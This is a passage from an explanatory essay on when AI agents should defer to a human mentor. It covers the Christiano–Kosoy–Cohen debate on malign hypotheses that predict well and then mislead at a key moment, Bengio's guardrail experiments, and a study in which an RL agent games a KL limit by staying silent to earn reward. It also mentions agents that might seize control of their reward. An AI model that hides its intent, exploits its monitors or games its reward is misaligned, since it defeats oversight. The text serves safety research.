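If the list of hypotheses is infinite, coverage can be zero. Suppose each parcel is a point on a graph of weight against size, and each hypothesis is a straight line with "move" on one side and "leave" on the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener place all the points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true line passing between them. The agreed region on each side is a polygon with its corners on the arc. Between any two neighbouring training points, the arc bulges out of the polygon, so for any new point there, some line consistent with the training data separates it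 from the polygon. The learner therefore declines every new case, however many examples it has seen.

Less contrived data can give good coverage. For straight-line boundaries, coverage depends on how many of the m training examples are needed to determine the version space. If the data come from a finite mixture of Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, that number grows only like (log m)^d, and the disputed region shrinks towards nothing as m increases. This is encouraging for two or three features, but for ten features and a million examples, (ln m)^d is about 250 billion, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

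The learner can apply the strategy to linear boundaries without listing any hypotheses. It adds the new case to the training set with the label "yes" and checks whether a line can still separate the two labels, then does the same with "no". If both checks succeed, lines that fit the training data can give the case different labels, so the learner declines to label it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also bound the error rate of a learner that answers some of the disputed cases. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the error rate is at most about 0.11% if the learner answers all of them, and roughly half that if it answers half. Requiring unanimity in this example means declining up to 7% of cases to avoid errors on about one case in a thousand. Declining that many may be worthwhile to prevent injuries, but not to prevent scuffed boxes. Like Freund and colleagues' guarantee, the calculation does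 not cover a parcel with a person beside it.

All of this assumes that one hypothesis is perfect. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops that assumption and aims to match the best hypothesis on every case the learner accepts. In favourable conditions, the share of declined cases shrinks like θ × √(1/m), where m is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The factor θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures the share of cases that hypotheses close to the best one can dispute together, relative to how much each differs from it. Suppose there are a million equally common situations and a million copies of the best hypothesis, each altered in a different situation. Each copy differs from the best hypothesis on a millionth of cases, but together they dispute all of them, so θ is a million. The strategy is also hard to compute exactly,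 so Wiener and El-Yaniv had to approximate it.

### Christiano's case

The single exceptions so far arose by accident from the list of hypotheses, but a hypothesis might also contain one on purpose. The researchers Paul Christiano, Vanessa Kosoy and Michael Cohen discussed this possibility in a 2021 forum debate about *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Cohen announced the imitation learner that takes the lowest plausible probability for each action. They were concerned about *malign hypotheses*, which predict well in order to gain influence and then recommend something harmful. One commenter gave the example of a hypothesis that simulates an alien civilisation. The aliens work out that somebody is using their predictions, predict correctly for as long as it suits them, and then give a false prediction when it matters most.

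Christiano asked how many questions the agent would need if there were many such hypotheses. His case has N hypotheses, one true and the rest malign, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one unknown decision, all the malign hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the true one recommends against it. On each of the other decisions, a different malign hypothesis recommends against the right action, while all the other hypotheses recommend it.

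On every decision, N − 1 hypotheses agree and one dissents. The dissenter is right on only one decision, and the agent cannot tell which. Christiano concluded that the agent has to ask about all N decisions. Cohen agreed but noted that the mentor's answers would eliminate some hypotheses. The exact worst case is N − 1 questions, the same as the limit for the enumeration algorithm.

In this case, a posterior-weighted agent with 1,000 equally probable hypotheses would see 99.9% agreement every time. At a threshold of 99%, it would never ask, so it would carry out the catastrophic action when that action came up. Its error budget allows this because it is only one error.

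If the hypotheses are equally probable, N is about 1/w. Christiano thought that w, the prior of a correct model of a human, was probably below 2^(−10^14). He wanted the number of questions to depend on the logarithm of w, but did not see how it could. Cohen replied that this case did not realistically describe the whole learning process. Most wrong hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things, he argued, so early answers would eliminate them in large batches, and the number of questions in this phase would be logarithmic. The agent would then be left with hypotheses that match the truth everywhere except at a chosen moment. The number of questions in that later phase would depend on the ratio between the prior probability of malign hypotheses and that of the truth. Christiano accepted that the early phase might last for a while, but he wanted a theorem about the later one.

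### Kosoy's margin rule

Kosoy proposed a rule whose cost depends on that ratio. It assumes that malign hypotheses have a total prior of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ. The agent discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ at the start. For each decision, let p_yes and p_no be the total *prior* of the remaining hypotheses on each side. The agent does not rescale these totals when it deletes hypotheses. The rule is:

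answer yes if p_yes > p_no + ε, or if p_no = 0;
answer no if p_no > p_yes + ε, or if p_yes = 0;
otherwise defer.

If "yes" leads by more than ε, it would still lead if every malign hypothesis were removed. The agent therefore gives the answer that a majority of the non-malign hypotheses support, without knowing which hypotheses are malign.

When the agent asks, the two sides differ by at most ε, so the answer deletes nearly half of the remaining prior as long as much more than ε remains. After about log₂(1/ε) questions, the remaining total is close to ε. Since each hypothesis has a prior of at least δ, at most about ε/δ of them can be left, and every further question deletes at least one. The number of deferrals is therefore at most about

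log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With 2^20 equally probable hypotheses and an ε of 1%, the agent defers roughly 10,500 times under Kosoy's rule, compared with 1,379 times under the posterior-weighted rule and 1,048,575 times under the unanimity rule. The comparison with the posterior-weighted rule is not quite fair, because that rule depends on someone correcting the agent's errors and Kosoy's does not.

The rule becomes stricter as the agent learns, because the totals shrink while ε stays the same. At first it is close to a majority vote, since a lead of 1% is enough. When the remaining total has fallen to ε, neither side can lead by more than ε, and the agent acts only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. In Christiano's case almost the whole prior is malign, so ε is close to 1 and ε/δ is close to N. The agent then needs unanimity from the beginning, so it acts no more often than it would under the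 unanimity rule.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for a Bayesian learner with a mentor who always answers the same way. For a mentor who acts partly at random, he expected the number to be about (ε/δ)², because a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious false prediction. Cohen was less sure that the result would carry over, since probabilities that shrink towards zero can still add up to infinity.

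Christiano had two practical worries besides the number of questions. The first, which Demski also raised, was the computation needed to run many hypotheses for every decision, in this case up to ε/δ of them. The second was that many AI systems using the rule might all stop to ask at the same moment. Kosoy thought that people could leave this problem to an AI. They would start with a single AI project that would research how to organise the world, instead of overseeing trillions of robots.

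### The dispute over ε/δ

Christiano gave "significant probability" to an ε/δ of 2^100 or more. An agent that asked a billion questions a second would need about forty trillion years to ask that many. In a prior that favours simple hypotheses, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, so the ratio reaches 2^100 if the true hypothesis takes 100 more bits to describe than the malign ones. Christiano said a difference of that size would not be surprising for models a trillion bits long.

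Cohen's best guess was that the true hypothesis is shorter than a malign one. A malign hypothesis has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be simpler on its own. Christiano objected that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. If the true hypothesis is a long simulation of a human, a malign hypothesis might be a short program that derives the same simulation by reasoning. He added that if Cohen were right, the agent could use the simplest hypothesis and would not need a consensus rule.

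Cohen also argued that the number of questions depends on how many malign hypotheses there are, not on their prior probability, because a single question at the right moment exposes a malign hypothesis however probable it is. Christiano replied that a higher prior probability implies a larger number of malign hypotheses. If one is 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, there must be about 2^100 others that are also shorter, if only because the first can be padded with meaningless bits. Cohen conceded the point.

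They then disagreed about whether malign hypotheses would spread out their false predictions. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same important moments, so that one answer would eliminate them all. Spreading out would help the malign hypotheses as a group by exhausting the mentor's patience, but no individual hypothesis would gain from doing so. Christiano thought that a moment chosen by many hypotheses would be a bad choice, because the agent would be almost certain to ask then. If the agent could ask a billion questions and there were two billion competent malign hypotheses, some of the two billion best opportunities would have at most an even chance of triggering a question. Cohen answered that the agent asks whenever a plausible hypothesis dissents, without rationing its questions in advance, so every opportunity is guarded. This protects the agent from errors only if the mentor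 is willing to answer every time, so it leaves the original problem of too many questions unsolved.

Kosoy at first argued that a high ratio would mean the world was very probably a malign simulation, in which case AI risk would be a minor concern, but she later withdrew this argument. A hypothesis about the agent's data has to specify both the laws of the world and where in that world the data come from. Specifying the location can take many bits. A malign hypothesis can save most of them by explaining that the data come from this particular place because it is a good place to attack.

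Kosoy proposed a prior that would reward short descriptions only for the laws of the world. It would draw the part that locates the data from a large, randomly generated machine, so that saving bits there would no longer be an advantage. Christiano found this approach frightening, because an attacker could exploit any flaw that remained in the prior. He preferred an agent that could notice whatever a reasoner inside one of its hypotheses could. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, since they would raise or lower the probabilities of malign and true hypotheses by the same factor.

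The two sides had not agreed on an estimate when the debate ended. A hundred bits is one ten-billionth of the length of a trillion-bit model, and none of these arguments is precise enough to rule out a difference of that size in either direction. Kosoy's formula therefore correctly describes what the overhead depends on, but it does not show that the overhead is low enough to be practical.

### The margin rule in the warehouse

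The parcel robot's four remaining hypotheses have priors of 0.06 for A, 0.03 for B, 0.009 for C and 0.001 for D. Suppose the designers set ε to 0.01. The robot should move a red, heavy parcel according to A and D, whose priors total 0.061, and leave it according to B and C, whose priors total 0.039. The lead of 0.022 is more than ε, so the robot moves the parcel with 61% of the posterior weight in favor. The posterior-weighted rule with a 99% threshold would defer. If the designers suspected A of being malign, they would have to set ε to at least 0.06, and the robot would ask.

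For a red, light parcel beside a person, A, B and C outweigh D by 0.099 to 0.001, so the robot moves the parcel at either setting. If D is true, somebody gets hurt, even though none of the four hypotheses is malign. A, B and C are ordinary descriptions of the training record that don't mention people.

Kosoy's proof excludes this possibility by assuming that an agent is safe if it follows any part of the prior that contains no malign hypotheses. She said she would like a formal justification for this assumption. She also pointed out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis. In the warehouse, a single action is enough to be dangerous. To make the robot ask about the person, the designers would have to set ε to at least 0.098, almost all of the remaining 0.1, and at that setting the robot asks whenever any of the four hypotheses disagrees with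 the others.

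## Improbable hypotheses that predict catastrophe

Under hypothesis D, which has 1% of the parcel robot's posterior, the robot must not move a parcel beside a person. Acting against D injures somebody if D is true, while following it only makes the mentor answer a needless question if D is false. An improbable hypothesis can also be dangerous if it permits a harmful action that all the others rule out.

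| Improbable hypothesis | Averaging over the posterior | Requiring unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| True warning: rejects a harmful action | The others outvote it, and the agent does harm | The agent asks |
| False warning: rejects a harmless action | The agent acts, rightly | The agent asks for nothing |
| False permission: approves a harmful action | The action keeps a small probability | The others block the action |

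### When the dissenter is right

Bengio and colleagues use a committee of wise people to illustrate a true warning. Each member has a theory of the world, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm. Averaging these estimates gives every member an equal vote, which works well if most members agree with the one who is right.

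Suppose instead that the committee has 1,000 members, and that the correct one puts the probability of harm at 100% while the other 999 put it at 0%. The average is 0.1%, so a guardrail that blocks actions when the average is above 1% allows the action. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks it, because the highest estimate can never be lower than the correct member's.

Yoshua Bengio gives a smaller example in a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot stands in front of two doors. Under one theory, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the other, it gets cake on the left and nothing on the right. If the theories are equally probable and the robot acts on one chosen at random, it has a 25% chance of killing people. A robot that considers both theories goes right.

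A robot that averages over the theories also goes right, unless the deadly theory is very improbable. Suppose the cake is worth 1, the deaths are worth −1,000, and the deadly theory has probability p. On average, going left is then worth (1 − p) − 1,000p and going right is worth p. The robot goes left if p is less than 1/1,002, about 0.1%.

### How the stakes change the decision

A robot that averages over hypotheses can still let an improbable one change its decision if it accounts for the size of the loss. Suppose D predicts that moving the parcel will kill the person, at a loss of 10,000 units. The expected loss from moving it is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units, while the loss from asking is 1 unit. The robot should therefore ask, even though there is a 99% probability that moving the parcel is the better choice. It should keep asking until D's probability falls below 0.01%.

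This is less strict than letting any single hypothesis block an action. If the hypothesis about the third of March has a one-in-a-billion probability and predicts a loss of 10,000 units, its expected loss is 0.00001 units, so the robot keeps working.

But nothing limits the loss that a hypothesis can predict. If a version of the third-of-March hypothesis predicts a loss of a trillion units, its expected loss is 1,000 and the robot has to ask. However small a hypothesis's probability p is, a predicted loss of more than 1/p will stop the robot. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary stranger who threatens enormous harm unless his victim hands over money. If the victim replies that the harm is improbable, the stranger threatens a larger one.

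A prior that favours simple hypotheses does not solve the problem. When a predicted loss is written out digit by digit, each extra digit multiplies the loss by ten and takes about 3.3 bits, which divides the hypothesis's probability by ten, so the expected loss stays about the same. But "ten to the power of a billion" is far shorter than the number written out in full. Predicted losses can therefore grow much faster than probabilities fall, and the total expected loss over all hypotheses may be infinite.

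Invented losses can also count against asking. Someone could just as easily add a hypothesis that calling the mentor today will destroy the city. An agent that weighs expected losses then has to compare two invented losses. The plain unanimity rule avoids this comparison, but only because it assumes asking is always acceptable.

### Bounded losses and plausibility cutoffs

One reply is to limit losses. Cohen and Hutter confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1. *SAGE* (2026), a design for guardrails around generative AI, likewise scales the loss from enabling a catastrophe to between 0 and 1. If the largest possible loss is M times the loss from asking, dissenting hypotheses with a total probability below 1/M can never make the agent ask.

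However, a realistic limit may be too high to help. Suppose the agent measures losses in minutes of human life, asking takes one minute, and the worst outcome is human extinction. Eight billion people with an average of 40 years left to live have a total of about 1.7 × 10^17 minutes left. A hypothesis with a probability of one in 10^17 can still stop the agent. A much lower limit would keep such hypotheses from interfering, but the agent would treat the death of a million people as no worse than any smaller disaster that reaches the limit.

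The other reply is the plausible-set rule, which ignores any hypothesis below the cutoff, whatever it predicts. With a suitable cutoff, the agent ignores a one-in-a-billion hypothesis even if it predicts extinction, but it also ignores a true warning that falls below the cutoff. The change at the cutoff is also abrupt. Cohen and Hutter's agent plans for the worst case in its set, so a hypothesis just inside the set counts as much as the most probable one but is ignored if its probability drops just below the cutoff.

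False warnings from hypotheses above the cutoff remain a problem. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. They have no limit on how much such theories would hamper an agent, though they suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 reinforcement learning study in which Gaskett tested agents that always plan for the worst possible outcome and found that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Gaskett proposed a milder version, in which the agent assumes that at each future step the worst action will occur only with some probability.

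*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a language model can produce any finite text, and no algorithm can decide which outputs break a policy, then a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often such false alarms would occur in practice, so an imperfect guard could still be useful.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

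Bengio and colleagues compared averaging with the plausible-set rule in a simulated *bandit*, the machine-learning term for a slot machine with several arms that pay out differently. Theirs had ten arms, and it exploded and ended the game if a single payout was too high. They added the explosion to imitate situations in which something a user wants more of, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

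The agent could see a list of ten zeros and ones describing each arm. A second list of ten zeros and ones, the reward vector, was hidden. An arm's average payout was the number of positions where both lists had a one, and each payout included random noise with a variance of 1. The agent began by considering all 2^10 = 1,024 possible reward vectors equally likely, and it updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each pull. It chose arms partly at random, favoring those it expected to pay more. A game lasted at most 25 pulls, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

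Before each pull, a guardrail rejected every arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion was above a threshold C. If it rejected all ten arms, the game ended. The researchers compared four ways of making the estimate:

- The averaging guardrail used the average over the agent's posterior.
- The α-set guardrail used the highest estimate among the plausible reward vectors.
- The product guardrail used the estimate of the vector with the largest product of posterior and predicted explosion probability.
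- The cheating guardrail knew the true reward vector, and served as a standard of comparison.

With a small enough C, the cheating guardrail prevented almost all explosions. At a C of 0.1 it allowed many, because the risk adds up over repeated pulls. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, about 93% of 25-pull games would end in one. The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions at small values of C but allowed frequent ones at larger values, and the agent generally earned less with it than with the cheating guardrail.

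The α-set guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it used few reward vectors and rarely rejected an arm, so explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but when C was 0.1, early explosions eventually reduced the total. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The product guardrail was about as cautious as the α-set guardrail with a small α, although its proof did not apply to this game.

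Since the true vector's prior is 1/1,024, the α-set guarantee at a δ of 5% requires an α below about 0.00005. At that setting, all 1,024 vectors are plausible before the first pull, so the guardrail initially requires unanimity. The effect of this can be calculated from the rules of the game. The bandit explodes at a payout of about 4.1, the highest average payout that a typical game's best arm offers. Before the first pull, an arm with four ones has an explosion probability of about 7% on average over the vectors, but 46% under the worst of them. At a C of 0.1, averaging therefore permits this arm and unanimity does not. Unanimity permits only arms with two ones or fewer. About 57% of games have no such arm and end before a single pull, compared with fewer than 1% under averaging.

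Larger values of α avoid this paralysis but lose the guarantee. In a separate test without guardrails, the highest plausible estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the overestimates came mostly from fairly safe arms. With a large α, the method usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The experiment also favoured averaging, because the researchers drew the true reward vector from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. This makes the averaged estimates correct in the long run, so designers who accept a certain risk per pull can set C to that level. The α-set is meant for cases where the agent underrates the true hypothesis, and none of the 10,000 games deliberately tested this. The experiment shows that the α-set guarantee sacrifices a lot of reward, but not how much protection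 it gives when the prior is wrong.

### LawZero's guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes placing a predictive system, the "Scientist AI", between a powerful agent and the world. The Scientist AI would examine each action the agent proposed and block or replace any that exceeded a harm threshold. The proposal does not settle whether this would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

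Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out the predictor in more detail. Several of them work at LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Their predictor is a network trained to approximate the posterior average, so their guardrail does not search for the most pessimistic plausible theory. It compares the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system releases an output with the probability if it withholds the output. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The rule is:

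withhold the output if ln(odds of harm if released) − ln(odds of harm if withheld) is at or above a threshold.

Because the rule uses relative increases, an improbable hypothesis can make the robot ask when the harm is otherwise rare. Suppose a person in the warehouse has a one-in-10,000 chance of injury whatever the robot does, and D, at 1%, predicts certain injury if the robot moves the parcel. Moving it then raises the odds of injury about a hundredfold, or 4.6 on the logarithmic scale. If the threshold is a tenfold increase, or 2.3, the robot asks. It stops asking only when D's probability falls below about 0.09%. A rise in the probability of injury from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which is below the threshold, so the robot would not ask.

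On its own, this rule would be vulnerable to invented catastrophes. If a disaster normally has a probability of one in a trillion, a one-in-a-billion hypothesis that predicts it raises that probability about a thousandfold. But the paper also raises all probabilities below a small number ε to ε. If ε is one in a million, both probabilities become one in a million, so the hypothesis has no effect. The paper makes this adjustment only to keep the logarithms finite, but it also acts as a plausibility cutoff.

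The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a way that leads to disaster. The argument is that such a predictor would need to make many coordinated errors, and training does not reward coordinating them. In one example, a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the probability of all 10,000 errors occurring together would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, since real errors need not be independent.

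The theorem offers little protection to the person standing beside the parcel, because a single underestimate can cause that injury and the paper's argument is about harms that are unlikely to result from one mistaken prediction. The argument also measures danger by the posterior itself and leaves out mistakes caused by a lack of data. If D is true but the evidence supports a probability of only 1%, a predictor that reports 1% counts as perfectly accurate. The paper states that whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards is a separate question.

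They also assume that the total risk stays acceptable over the whole deployment, since many small increases could add up. For systems that run for a limited time, they suggest dividing a total risk budget among the individual outputs, but leave the details to future work.

### How an optimiser exploits a false permission

Many systems learn to predict what a trusted person would do rather than take a vote among hypotheses. A prediction averaged over the hypotheses gives some probability to every action that any of them predicts, so a hypothesis with 1% of the posterior still has an effect, though it could not win a vote. Even a small probability can matter if an agent has an incentive to look for actions that only this hypothesis predicts.

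Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, examine this danger in a common method for training language models. Developers train a model to earn a reward, but the reward is an imperfect measure of what they want. To prevent strange behaviour, they keep the model close to a *base policy*, usually an earlier model that imitates human text. The standard measure of distance is the *KL divergence*. If π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and β(a) is the base policy's probability,

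KL(π‖β) = sum over actions a of π(a) × ln(π(a)/β(a)).

An agent that always takes an action to which the base policy gives a probability of 1% incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). If the base policy gives the action a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite. This is a strong safeguard if the base policy is the trusted person's actual policy, but in practice the base policy is a prediction of what that person would do.

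Suppose the robot's mentor never throws parcels. The robot has not yet seen what the mentor does when an aisle is blocked, and a hypothesis with 1% of the posterior predicts that the mentor then throws parcels all day. When an aisle is first blocked, the averaged prediction therefore gives throwing a probability of 1%. If throwing parcels is faster and earns more reward, the robot can throw one, which adds 4.6 nats to its divergence from the averaged prediction. Only the throwing hypothesis gave this throw any probability, so its posterior rises to 100%, and later throws add nothing to the divergence. The robot stays within a limit of 5 nats, but its divergence from the real mentor is infinite.

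Cohen and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen to an ideal Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses are computer programs, with a prior that halves for every extra bit of length. The proof runs as follows:

1. Let E be an event that has never happened before and is simple to describe. Let π* be a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward, which a short program can find by searching.
2. For every program that predicts the mentor, there is an altered copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts π* afterwards.
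3. The alteration takes some number of extra bits, Δ, to describe the event, the reward and the search. Each copy's prior is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
4. As in the precedent theorem, no data can change the relative odds of copies and originals until E happens.
5. When E happens, at least about 2^−Δ of the averaged prediction follows π*. An agent that switches to π* pays at most about Δ bits in its whole lifetime.

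This bound does not depend on how carefully the mentor behaved or how long the imitator watched. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and it helps extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

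The result is a safety concern if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that takes control of its own reward and prevents people from interfering. The theorem shows only that a KL limit would not rule out such a policy, not that every agent would find it.

A different measure of distance would not necessarily help. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that an optimiser with a limit on this distance raises the probability of only reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy copies the mentor perfectly.

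### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a large language model, played the student and also served as the base policy. After each reply from the student, a second model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation was 256 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and designed the agent so that it could not exceed this budget.

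The agent learned to say nothing, which left room for many more replies from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came at the start. Once the conversation contained a few empty messages, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more of them, so the agent could remain silent with little further divergence. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

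With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can consistently behave in a way that the base policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real human behaviour than from the model that imitated it, as their theory predicts. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the unmodified Mixtral to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time.

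In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The agents used fewer nats per token, but once an agent had used the nats needed to switch, it could benefit from the switch for longer. A limit on the average number of nats per token can therefore be falsely reassuring.

The experiment is small, with three usable training runs for each budget and a single task. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian average, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The experiment therefore does not test whether the most rewarding policies are generally simple, but it does support the claim that an optimiser can change behaviour lastingly by incurring one early penalty.

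### Replacing the average with the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any policy in its plausible set gives it. If the mentor's true policy is in that set, the ratio π(a)/β(a), and therefore the KL divergence, is at least as large as it would be with the real mentor as the base policy, so any KL budget limits the agent at least as tightly.

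In the example of the blocked aisle, the true hypothesis gives throwing a probability of zero, so the minimum across hypotheses is zero and no budget is large enough to allow a throw. A false hypothesis that permits throwing can't change this, however probable it is. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from avoiding what the mentor would never do to avoiding what the mentor *might* never do.

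Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent ask for help when disagreement among the plausible hypotheses leaves no action within budget. They also concede that staying close to human behaviour would limit what a highly capable agent could achieve.

Their larger difficulty is that nobody has a practical way to compute this base policy for a large model. Taking the minimum over several trained models might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses.

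*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead, which is easier. It trains a reward model to give cautious scores and optimises a language model against them. With an ordinary reward model, removing the KL penalty made the results much worse. With the pessimistic one, removing it raised the win rate from 36.0% to 40.8%, even though the KL divergence rose from 11.6 to 114.0. This suggests that cautious scores can partly replace the KL penalty. But a win rate measures ordinary quality, so the result is not evidence about rare catastrophic actions.

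### Is it safe to defer?

So far, heeding a false warning has only taken up the mentor's time. Now suppose the parcel is slipping off a shelf above the person, with a 3% chance of falling and injuring them before the mentor answers. Moving it would certainly injure them if D is true and would be harmless otherwise, so moving it carries a 1% risk of injury and waiting carries a 3% risk. A robot that requires unanimity waits because moving is worse than waiting under D, and so it triples the risk of injury by heeding a warning that is probably false.

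Bengio and colleagues (2026) state that their framework assumes withholding an output is the conservative choice. Where abstaining is risky, they say, the threshold needs separate analysis, and an agent needs a cautious default action to fall back on. *SAGE* includes such a fallback. It sets a ceiling on risk and considers several responses, from a normal answer through a refusal to an emergency procedure. If none stays below the ceiling, it selects the least catastrophic lawful one without raising the ceiling for later decisions. A warehouse robot could likewise have a third option, such as sounding an alarm so that the person steps away.

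A mentor who answers promptly can still be wrong. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. Their design avoids this danger by having the mentor choose the action instead of judging the agent's plan.

Asking a fallible mentor is often still worthwhile. Suppose that if D is true, the mentor overlooks the danger 20% of the time, and moving the parcel would cause a loss of 10,000 units. Acting alone has an expected loss of 100 units. Asking reduces this to 0.01 × 0.2 × 10,000 + 1 = 21 units, including the 1 unit lost by asking. If the mentor says "move it", D's probability falls only to about 0.2%. The remaining expected loss is about 20 units, so asking somebody else would be worth another unit.

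The agent can also read too much into an answer. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent that consulted a risk-forecasting program while handling an appeal to restore a video. The program returned a score of zero. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the procedural requirements and filed the appeal as planned, but a forecast of no risk does not give an agent permission to act. An agent would make a similar mistake if it treated a mentor's answer to one question as settling others it had failed to ask.

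Finally, a mentor has limited time. A mentor who answers one question a minute for eight hours can answer 480 a day. If ten robots each send 100 questions a day, the backlog grows by 520 a day. To keep up, the mentor would have to spend less than half a minute on each question, and would probably make more mistakes. If only one warning in 10,000 is true, the mentor will also have approved thousands of harmless actions before the dangerous one arrives, and may approve that one out of habit.

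The mentor could start with the questions that have the highest expected losses, but the robots would still need a rule for the rest. If they leave those parcels where they are, no disputed move injures anyone, but the parcels may eventually block a fire exit. If they move the parcels without asking, they make exactly the decisions they wanted help with.

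## How each rule depends on the prior and on the list of hypotheses

Before any data arrive, the robots' designers choose which hypotheses to list and what prior probability to give each one. These choices partly determine how often the robots ask and which dangers they ask about.

### Data that cannot settle the question

Bayes' rule for comparing two hypotheses, A and D, is:

posterior odds of A to D = prior odds of A to D × P(data | A) / P(data | D).

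If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the last factor is 1 and the odds keep the value the designers set. This holds even if the mentor makes mistakes, as long as the mistakes are equally likely under both hypotheses. In the warehouse, if nobody ever stands near a parcel, A stays sixty times as probable as D even after ten million parcels.

When the data contain no errors, the vote share is the prior rescaled over the hypotheses that the data have not refuted. The 99% agreement on moving a red, light parcel beside a person therefore comes from the prior, not from evidence against D.

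Suppose a second team of engineers gives the four hypotheses equal priors of 0.025 each. The same training record leaves the same four, but D now has 25% of the posterior instead of 1%. With a threshold of 95%, the first team's robot moves the parcel and the second team's robot asks. Neither team has an observation that supports its choice of priors. The first team's robot would also ask even if D's prior rose only from 0.001 to just over 0.0052 and the others stayed the same, because D would then hold more than 5% of the posterior.

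The prior matters less as data accumulate if the hypotheses make different predictions about the data. For example, a single reliable answer about a parcel beside a person would distinguish A from D. But an agent needs a rule for deferral mainly in situations unlike its training, where the prior still determines the result.

One remedy is to look for a different kind of data. Taylor and colleagues describe a learner that would create a picture of an American tank on a sunny day, or find one in a large unlabelled collection, and ask a person to label it. The label would refute the brightness hypothesis. The parcel robot could likewise ask about people before anyone walked past, but only if some hypothesis on its list treated people differently. New ambiguities can appear after such tests. In their example, the Soviets learn that the classifier is in use and start disguising their tanks as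 American ones.

### Which hypotheses are on the list

The second team's priors make no difference to a robot that requires unanimity. But if D's prior is zero, the robot moves the parcel, and later evidence can't raise D's probability because Bayes' rule keeps a zero prior at zero. The unanimity rule therefore depends on the prior only through which hypotheses have nonzero probability.

Designers could try to settle this by including every hypothesis up to some length. Suppose that in the robot's language "unless" takes two bits, and naming one of the sixteen conditions it can sense takes four. D is then six bits longer than A. A hypothesis that adds an exception for a particular date is about 10.5 bits longer than A, because picking one day out of 366 takes about 8.5 bits. A limit of eight bits beyond A would include D and exclude the hypothesis with an exception for the third of March.

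This works only because the robot has a sensor for people. A robot with only a camera and a clock would have to define a person in pixels, which might take thousands of bits. Any length limit that admitted D would then also admit an exception for every day of the year, so the unanimous robot would ask on every date it had not yet worked. With a weighted vote that favoured short hypotheses, the robot would ask too rarely, because D would have almost no weight. Taylor and colleagues' warning that a Bayesian learner needs the right variables also applies to the unanimity rule.

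### How the list divides the possibilities

The plausible-set rule depends on how finely the list divides the possibilities. Hypothesis D forbids moving parcels when a person is near, without specifying how near. Suppose the designers replace it with ten versions that set the distance at one metre, two metres and so on up to ten, each with a posterior of 0.1%. When a person stands half a metre away, all ten forbid the move, and their combined posterior is 1%, the same as D's was.

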